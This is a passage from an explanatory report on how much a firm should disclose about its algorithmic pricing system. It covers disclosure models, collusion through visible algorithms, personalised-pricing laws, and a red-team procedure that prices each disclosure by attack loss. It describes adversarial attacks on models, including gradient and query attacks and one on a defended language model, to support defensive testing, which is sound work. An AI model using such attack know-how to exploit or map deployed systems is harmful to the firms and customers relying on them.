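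Li and Li (2023), in *Beating the Algorithm*, reach a happier conclusion for customers. In their model, the firm chooses the share of customers, $\rho$, whose type its data will identify. High-demand customers buy $H - p$ units at a price $p$, and low-demand customers buy $L - p$. A high-demand customer can pay $c$ to look like a low-demand one. If the firm discloses $\rho$, its best choice, provided that faking is cheap enough to be a threat and high-demand customers aren't too large a share, is

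$$\rho^* = \frac{8c}{(H-L)(3H-L)},$$

which is just low enough that nobody bothers to fake their data. With $H = 3$, $L = 2$ and $c = 0.3$, this is 2.4 / 7 = 34%. If customers can't see $\rho$, the firm has nothing to gain from restraint and collects data on everyone. Customers expect that, and with equal numbers of each type, every high-demand customer fakes.

| | Scope disclosed | Scope secret |
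|---|---|---|
| Customers the firm tries to identify | 34% | 100% |
| High-demand customers who fake their data | None | All |
| Firm's profit per customer | 1.584 | 1.563 |
| Consumer surplus per customer | 0.874 | 0.756 |

Disclosure raises profit by only 1.4% in this model but raises consumer surplus by about 16%, mostly because high-demand customers no longer spend 0.3 each on faking. In the previous model, disclosure hurt customers because secrecy had forced the firm to cut its prices. The result here also depends on customers being able to falsify their data. If they can only hide it, the firm does best by collecting everything, since low-demand customers have no reason to hide their data and anyone who does must have high demand.

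In both models, the firm gains because disclosure lets it commit to collecting less data. This works only if customers can verify what the firm discloses. Otherwise, it would promise to collect little and then collect everything. Neither model gives a firm any reason to publish the formula that turns data into prices.

Disclosure can also change how customers interpret what a firm shows them. *Algorithm Transparency and Search Manipulation* (Boleslavsky, Jungbauer and Shadmehr, 2026) models a platform that earns more from one of two products and decides which to show first. If the algorithm is secret, the platform does best by always showing the profitable product first, so the product's position doesn't indicate whether it suits the customer. If customers understand the algorithm, the position is informative, and the platform can design the ordering to persuade them. This helps customers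 who already think the profitable product is fairly likely to suit them. When they think it unlikely, the platform may show the other product first as a discouraging signal about that product, which encourages them to keep searching. Customers for whom searching takes too much effort are then worse off than under secrecy.

### A visible rule as a commitment to rivals

A firm may want a rival to see its algorithm even if it would rather hide it from customers. In *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, Salcedo (2016) considers firms that commit to pricing algorithms for a short time, during which competitors may learn what the algorithms do. He argues that this inevitably leads to collusion within certain parameter ranges.

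Salcedo illustrates the idea with two firms that can each charge a high or a low price. Both earn 2 a day at the high price and 1 at the low price. If only one charges the low price, it earns 3 and the other earns 0. Suppose firm 1's algorithm copies whatever firm 2 charges, and does so almost immediately. Undercutting then earns firm 2 only 1 on the first day instead of 3. If there is a probability $\mu$ that firm 1 replaces its algorithm before the second day, the most firm 2 can earn over two days by starting with the low price is

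$$1 + (1-\mu)\times 1 + \mu \times 3 = 2 + 2\mu.$$

If firm 2 starts with the high price, it earns 2 on the first day and 2 on the second if the algorithm stays. Even if it earns nothing under a new algorithm, its expected total is at least $4 - 2\mu$. The high price is therefore better whenever $\mu$ is below one half. With $\mu = 0.1$, its expected total is at least 3.8 with the high price and at most 2.2 with the low one.

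Firm 1's algorithm deters firm 2 from cutting its price only if firm 2 knows that firm 1 will match the cut and expects the algorithm to stay in place long enough to matter. If the algorithm is secret, firm 2 can't know this until it has tested the response. If firm 1 can replace the algorithm at any moment, it hasn't committed to matching. Both firms therefore gain when firm 2 can see the algorithm, while their customers pay the high price.

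*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion* objects that Salcedo's result requires each algorithm to be able to observe and decode the others while they stay unchanged, and calls the result's practical relevance controversial. The objection is fair if the model is meant to describe markets where firms keep their algorithms secret. It is weaker for a firm that publishes its algorithm, because rivals would not have to decode it. The firm would still have to leave the algorithm unchanged long enough for Salcedo's result to hold.

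Revealing a pricing algorithm helps a firm only if the rival's best response also benefits the firm. If a rival knows that the firm's algorithm matches price cuts, it has no reason to undercut. The bookseller bordeebook's algorithm always charged more than its competitor, so publishing it would only have given the competitor every sale.

Firms can also reveal what they know about the market. In *Strategic Information Disclosure in Algorithmic Pricing*, Wang and Ye (2026) simulated two Q-learning firms that receive information about demand from a third party. In theory, firms that care little about future profits should collude more successfully without the information, because knowing that demand is high makes undercutting more tempting. More patient firms should earn more with it, because they can adjust their prices to demand without undercutting each other. The simulations showed the opposite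 in both cases. Models of rational firms may therefore be a poor guide to how disclosure affects prices set by learning algorithms.

### Who learns the rule

Each of these models has one audience, but a rule posted on a website reaches everyone. The commitment to match price cuts deters a rival from undercutting only if the rival knows about it, so telling only customers would not work. In the hiring example, telling only a rival employer would leave applicants' behaviour unchanged and teach the rival to look for glasses. Telling only some applicants would let them imitate strong candidates without changing how the rest behave, so the predictor would lose some accuracy and the firm might not get more educated workers in return.

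The same disclosure can also help a firm with customers and hurt it with rivals. An insurer that publishes its full formula to encourage customers to install alarms also shows rivals how it responds to their prices. Customers don't need that part of the formula to decide whether an alarm is worthwhile. None of these models includes both customers and rivals responding to the same disclosure, so they can't show whether the firm's gain from customers would outweigh its loss to rivals.

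## Deciding what to disclose about a pricing system

A firm can't always choose what to disclose. Some governments require sellers to tell customers when an algorithm uses their personal data to set a price, and others ban the practice for certain goods. These rules concern personal data, so a seller whose algorithm uses only its stock levels and competitors' prices can usually keep quiet about it. The firm can therefore decide how much to reveal about the part of its system that would interest a rival most.

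### Notices and bans

Since 10 November 2025, the New York State Senate's *Section 349-A* (2025) has required businesses to disclose when an algorithm used a New York consumer's personal data to set the price shown to that consumer. The notice must appear at or near the price and read "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA". Personal data means anything that someone could reasonably link to a particular consumer or device. Insurers and many financial institutions are exempt. If a business ignores a warning letter from the attorney general, a court can fine it up to $1,000 per violation without proof that anyone lost money.

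Connecticut will require different wording from 1 July 2027, according to the National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire*. Retailers and delivery services there generally won't be allowed to personalise prices. Other online sellers that personalise prices must show the notice "THIS PRICE WAS INCREASED USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA", or something very similar, unless the price is discounted or a genuine market price. Mondaq's *FTC Proposes Enforcement Policy Statement On Personalized Pricing* gives a starting date of October 2026, but Connecticut revised these provisions several times during 2026, and the later date appears to be current.

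The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, wants firms to reveal more. Its *Proposed Enforcement Policy Statement Regarding Personalized Pricing* (August 2026) says that where customers reasonably expect everyone to see the same price, a seller should disclose that the price is personalised, the basis for personalising it and the types of data involved. The FTC accepts that it has no power to ban personalised pricing outright, but it considers failing to disclose this in such cases a likely violation of the law against unfair and deceptive practices.

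Since May 2022, the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online sellers to tell consumers before they buy if automated decision-making personalised the price, but it doesn't require sellers to explain how.

Under a ban, the price is unlawful even if the firm gives notice. Maryland bans food shops of at least 15,000 square feet and food delivery services from using personal data to charge an individual consumer more for tax-exempt food. The National Law Review's *New Jersey Enacts Laws Regulating Algorithmic Pricing and Consumer Cost Protections* describes a ban on "surveillance pricing" that covers groceries and other goods. The term is the usual legal name for algorithmic prices based on personal data.

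| Place | Rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | Notice that an algorithm used personal data | In force since 10 November 2025 |
| European Union | Notice that automated decision-making personalised the price | In force since May 2022 |
| Connecticut | Ban for retailers and delivery services, notice for other online sellers | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| United States (FTC) | Notice of personalisation, its basis and the types of data | Proposal |
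| Maryland | Ban on higher personalised food prices | In force since 1 October 2026 |
| New Jersey | Ban for groceries and other covered goods | Starts on 1 August 2027 |
| New York City | Ban, with exemptions for some discounts | Passed by the Council on 12 November 2026 |

Three of these could soon change. Comments on the FTC's proposal closed on 25 September, and the agency does not seem to have issued a final version. New York's legislature passed a bill in June that would replace the state's notice with a ban, but the governor had not signed it by late November. In New York City, the mayor had 30 days to sign or veto the Council's bill, which becomes law if he does neither (Common Dreams, *New York City Fights 'Predatory Corporate Tactics' With Ban on Surveillance Pricing*). On 2 December, *Dynamic Pricing Laws Raise Stakes For Retailers' Data Use* (Tagvoryan, Reilly and Topper, 2026)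 described the bill only as approved by the Council.

*New York City Passes Personalized Pricing Law* (2026), by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, reports that the mayor had already said he would sign the bill. The ban would take effect a year later and may face a challenge on free-speech grounds. It would also require a business that offers a permitted personalised discount to let customers ask which personal data it considered in setting a particular price, and how.

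### What a notice gives away

A bare notice shows that a firm uses personal data, but not how. Suppose a customer in New York sees a price of $100 with the state's notice beside it. The wording would be the same whether the data had raised the price from $80 or lowered it from $120, and whether the firm had used a postcode or five years of purchases. The customer would learn more by requesting a second quote from a different device.

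Under Connecticut's wording, a customer who sees the notice at $100 also learns that the price would probably have been lower without the personal data. They could change one detail at a time until the notice disappears, much as a label-only attacker looks for a decision boundary. But the customer can also see the price, and changes in it are far more informative. The notice mainly adds a reference point by showing whether the customer's price is above the ordinary one.

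The FTC's proposal would reveal part of the feature representation, which is grey-box knowledge. Mondaq reports that the FTC would probably consider it misleading to call a price "specially selected", but would probably accept an accurate notice that the price reflects the customer's estimated willingness to pay, based on earlier purchases through the same account. Customers who read that notice would know to try shopping without logging in.

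The FTC expects customers to react this way, and lists private browsing, virtual private networks and switching retailers among the steps informed customers can take to avoid a higher price. The regulator counts customers' ability to disguise their devices as one reason to require disclosure, though a firm may regard it as manipulation. The firm should therefore assume that customers will act on any input it names, and check or correct for details they can easily change.

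New York City's duty to explain prices could reveal even more. If each answer shows whether each detail raised or lowered the price, a customer can learn the direction of several effects from one request, but only one by comparing two quotes that differ in a single detail. It isn't clear how thorough the city will expect explanations to be. A firm can probably limit what it reveals by explaining the particular price instead of the whole formula.

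None of these rules requires a firm to publish its weights, code or training data. They also require the least openness in insurance and credit, which are some of the markets where openness is most likely to help, because customers who know how prices are set may respond by becoming less risky. Insurers are exempt from New York's notice requirement, and the FTC accepts that insurance and credit prices have to depend on the individual.

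### What each item would reveal

The remaining choices are easier to make one item at a time, because each gives a different kind of knowledge to different people.

| Item | Knowledge it gives | Who could use it | Would observation reveal it anyway? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice that personal data are used | Almost none | Customers who might disguise themselves or leave | Usually, when people compare prices |
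| List of inputs | Grey-box | Customers, rivals and data suppliers | Partly, for inputs that someone thinks to vary |
| Direction of each input's effect | Grey-box, close to the signs of the gradient | Anyone who controls an input | Yes, where the observer can vary the input |
| Weights | White-box, if the attacker also knows the architecture | Anyone who controls an input | Yes for a simple formula, only roughly for a large network |
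| Code | Architecture, and often the limits and safeguards too | Rivals and other skilled attackers | Rarely in full |
| Training data | Grey-box, and enough to train a substitute | Rivals | No |
| Update schedule | None about the model, but it shows how long other knowledge will last | Rivals | Yes, after several updates |
| Price limits | The range or speed of the output | Rivals and data suppliers | Only when somebody pushes the price to the limit |
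| Safeguards | Knowledge of the defence | Anyone planning an adaptive attack | Fixed rules yes, random checks no |

Publishing whether each input raises or lowers the price gives away little if the firm already gives quotes freely. A customer who can vary 20 inputs can learn this for all of them from 21 quotes, and if the formula is linear, those quotes also reveal the weights. But customers can't vary the firm's stock level or its market data, so they won't learn the effect of those inputs this way.

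The list of inputs is sensitive because it could show a data supplier which fields of its feed the algorithm reads. A supplier who never sees the firm's prices may have no other way to find out. Customers don't need this information, so a firm can tell them which personal details it uses without naming the fields in its market data.

Some items can also be reproduced from others. If a firm published its code and complete training data, keeping the weights secret would protect very little, because anyone could retrain the model. The training data may also contain customer records, which is a separate reason not to publish it.

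Whether a shop should disclose a price limit can depend on its rivals' costs. Suppose the shop's algorithm follows competitors' prices down but never goes below $40, and a rival can still make a profit at $38. If the rival knows the floor, it can charge $39.99 and be sure that the shop won't match it. Otherwise, it has to keep cutting its price until the shop stops following, and it gives up margin on every sale along the way, so the shop should hide the floor. But if the rival needed at least $45 to make a profit, publishing the floor might deter a price war that the rival couldn't win.

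A limit on how fast prices can change holds up better when everyone knows about it. If the shop never cuts its price by more than 15% a day, an attacker needs at least four days to push it from $100 to below $60. An attacker who knows the limit can plan around it but can't make the price fall faster.

A firm can use Kerckhoffs's principle to decide which safeguards to describe publicly. It can describe a safeguard if the only details it must hide are secrets it can replace quickly. The random checks on market data described earlier meet this condition, but a fixed threshold for ignoring unusual prices doesn't.

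### How long secrecy delays a rival

The attacker of Rocher and colleagues needed at most 1,562 observed responses to map CAL, one of the pricing algorithms they tested. How long this would take in a real market depends on how often prices change:

$$1{,}562 \times 5 \text{ minutes} = 7{,}810 \text{ minutes} \approx 5.4 \text{ days}, \qquad \frac{1{,}562 \text{ days}}{365.25} \approx 4.3 \text{ years}.$$

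A rival with the whole algorithm could do the same exploration on a computer almost at once. Keeping the algorithm secret therefore delays the rival by less than a week if prices change every five minutes, but by more than four years if they change once a day.

The calculation relies on several assumptions:

- There are two firms, and each can charge 25 different prices.
- The target responds once to each change, and its response depends only on the two current prices.
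- There is no randomness, so the rival has to observe each response only once.
- The rival can afford to change its own price every time.
- The algorithm stays the same throughout.

Changing them can greatly raise or lower the answer. An attacker could identify the if-then rules described earlier from as few as six responses, and the attacker needed at most 438 to find the best prices for sharing profits with KLN, another of the tested algorithms. But if the target's replies also depended on ten levels of stock, the rival would need about 15,620 responses, assuming it could see the stock level and the work grew in proportion.

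| Responses needed | One every 5 minutes | One an hour | One a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (if-then rule, minimum) | 30 minutes | 6 hours | 6 days |
| 438 (KLN, shared profits) | 1.5 days | 18 days | 1.2 years |
| 1,562 (CAL, full map) | 5.4 days | 65 days | 4.3 years |
| 15,620 (ten levels of stock) | 54 days | 1.8 years | 43 years |

How much the delay matters depends on how long the algorithm stays in use. If the rival needs $N$ responses and there are $R$ price changes between updates, secrecy keeps the rival from having a full map for a fraction $\min(1, N/R)$ of the time each version is in use. With a price change every five minutes and an update every week, $R$ is 2,016. Mapping CAL would take 77% of the week and leave the rival about 38 hours to exploit what it had learned. With yearly updates, mapping would take only 1.5% of the year. The rival could profit from a partial map earlier,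 however, and an update sets it back only if the new version responds differently.

Knowing the update schedule also helps a rival, because it can start exploring right after a weekly update. A rival that starts at a random time has only a 23% chance of finishing before the next update, because it would have to start within the first 454 of the 2,016 periods between updates. It would probably work out a regular schedule after a few weeks, though, so updating at irregular intervals protects the firm for longer than hiding a regular schedule.

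Keeping the model private could matter much more for a pricing system built on deep reinforcement learning, since Gleave and colleagues used 20 million steps to train an attacker, which would take 190 years at one step every five minutes. Secrecy gives much less protection against customers who can request quotes. They can work out a linear formula with 20 inputs from 21 quotes, which takes 21 minutes at one quote a minute.

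### Who should receive what

A firm can't reliably keep what it tells customers from its rivals, because rivals' employees can shop there too. General notices should therefore contain only what the firm is willing to let rivals and suppliers read. An explanation of one customer's own price is safer, since it shows only how the algorithm prices customers with similar details. Someone could still collect many explanations through several accounts, so the firm should limit and record these explanations as it does quotes.

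Regulators often require firms to disclose information. On 28 October 2026, the FTC (2026) ordered nine companies, including airlines, ride-sharing firms and food-delivery firms, to hand over detailed information about personalised pricing. Companies that receive such an order must answer it or formally ask for it to be limited or withdrawn, according to the National Law Review's *FTC to Launch New Study on Personalized Pricing*. New York City's ban would let the city demand a firm's pricing procedures and the underlying data. Some of what a regulator learns may later become public. The FTC issued similar orders in 2024 and published summaries of its staff's research in January 2025. Wherever the law allows, a firm should therefore agree with the regulator on how sensitive details will be handled before handing them over.

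Vendors need the same attention, because a company that builds pricing software for several competitors may already have each one's code and weights. A contract should state which of the vendor's staff can see the firm's system and whether the vendor may use the firm's data for other clients. Since January 2026, it has been illegal in California to use or distribute an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade if the algorithm relies on competitors' data and two or more parties use it to influence prices.

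Outside auditors working under a confidentiality agreement have the strongest case for full access. If reading a system's internal activations cuts the practice needed to attack it tenfold, as in the football experiment, an auditor with that access could find a weakness with far less testing. Restricting access can also make a system look safer than it is. The defended language model described earlier was more vulnerable to an attack that used its gradients, and an auditor who could only send queries couldn't have run that attack.

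An auditor who can only watch posted prices faces the same delay as a rival. If the firm changes its prices once a day, mapping an algorithm like CAL from outside would take 4.3 years, which is too long for an annual audit. An auditor with a copy of the algorithm could map it in a simulator in almost no time. For pricing, this difference in speed is probably a stronger argument for inside access than the football result, although nobody seems to have compared auditors with different levels of access to a pricing system.

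Auditors also need to test the system from outside, because query attacks such as the Square Attack can find weaknesses that masked gradients hide.

Giving auditors inside access creates risks, since they may later work for a competitor. The firm can restrict whom they work for afterwards and have them run their tests on its own computers, so that they never take away a copy of the system. The auditors can then publish which attacks they tried and how much each could have cost, without the details needed to repeat them.

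An audit can also back up a firm's promise to collect less personal data. Such a promise helps the firm only if customers can verify it, and most couldn't do that themselves, even with the code. An auditor with access to the firm's records could check it for them while the formula stayed private.

### A procedure for deciding

A firm that decides what to hide before testing its pricing system can't know whether it is relying on secrecy.

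1. Find out which personalised prices are legal in each place where the firm sells, and write the notices that those places require.
2. List everyone who can alter an input, what they would gain from a different price and what they can already observe.
3. Give a testing team the weights, code, training data, update schedule, price limits and safeguards, together with a simulated market. Have the team attack as a rival, a customer and a data supplier would, using both gradients and ordinary queries. The simulated rival should aim for its own profit as well as the firm's losses.
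4. Fix anything that could cause a loss the firm can't afford. This may mean verifying more inputs, limiting how far one competitor's price can move the firm's own, or taking the final price out of a language model's hands.
5. Have the team develop new attacks against the repaired system. KataGo's repairs stopped the known attacks but not the new ones.
6. Repeat the tests with less knowledge, starting from what an outsider can observe and adding the items that the firm is thinking of publishing.
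7. Publish an item if its benefit is greater than the extra loss it allows. For each secret that remains, decide how the firm would notice a leak and how quickly it could change the secret.

Step 6 puts a price on each disclosure. If $K$ is what attackers already know and $L(K)$ is the largest loss that the testers can cause with that knowledge, then publishing item $j$ costs

$$L(K \cup \{j\}) - L(K).$$

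Suppose a hotel-booking site gets the following results after its repairs:

| What the testers know | Largest monthly loss |
|---|---|
| Only what outsiders can observe | $11,000 |
| Also the personal details used and the direction of each effect | $12,000 |
| Also the lowest price the site will charge | $19,000 |
| Everything | $23,000 |

Publishing the details and directions would cost the site up to $1,000 a month. That may be worthwhile if it leads more customers to trust the site's prices, or if the law already requires the site to disclose most of this information. Publishing the price floor as well would cost another $7,000. If a former employee gave everything to a rival, the site would lose $23,000 (last row), so the owners should be sure they can accept that loss before they consider the smaller ones.

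The harm from disclosing an item depends on what attackers already know. If the site had already published its weights, revealing the directions would do no further harm, because the weights include them. The firm should therefore test the items it plans to publish both separately and together.

The testers' figures are also minimums, so a small difference between two rows may only mean that the team hasn't found a way to use the extra information. An independent team is a useful check, particularly before the firm publishes something it can't easily change, such as the model's basic design.

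The firm needs to repeat the tests and check its notices after any major update. A notice that was accurate for the old version could mislead customers about the new one. In the FTC's view, a misleading explanation of why a price is personalised may itself be a violation.
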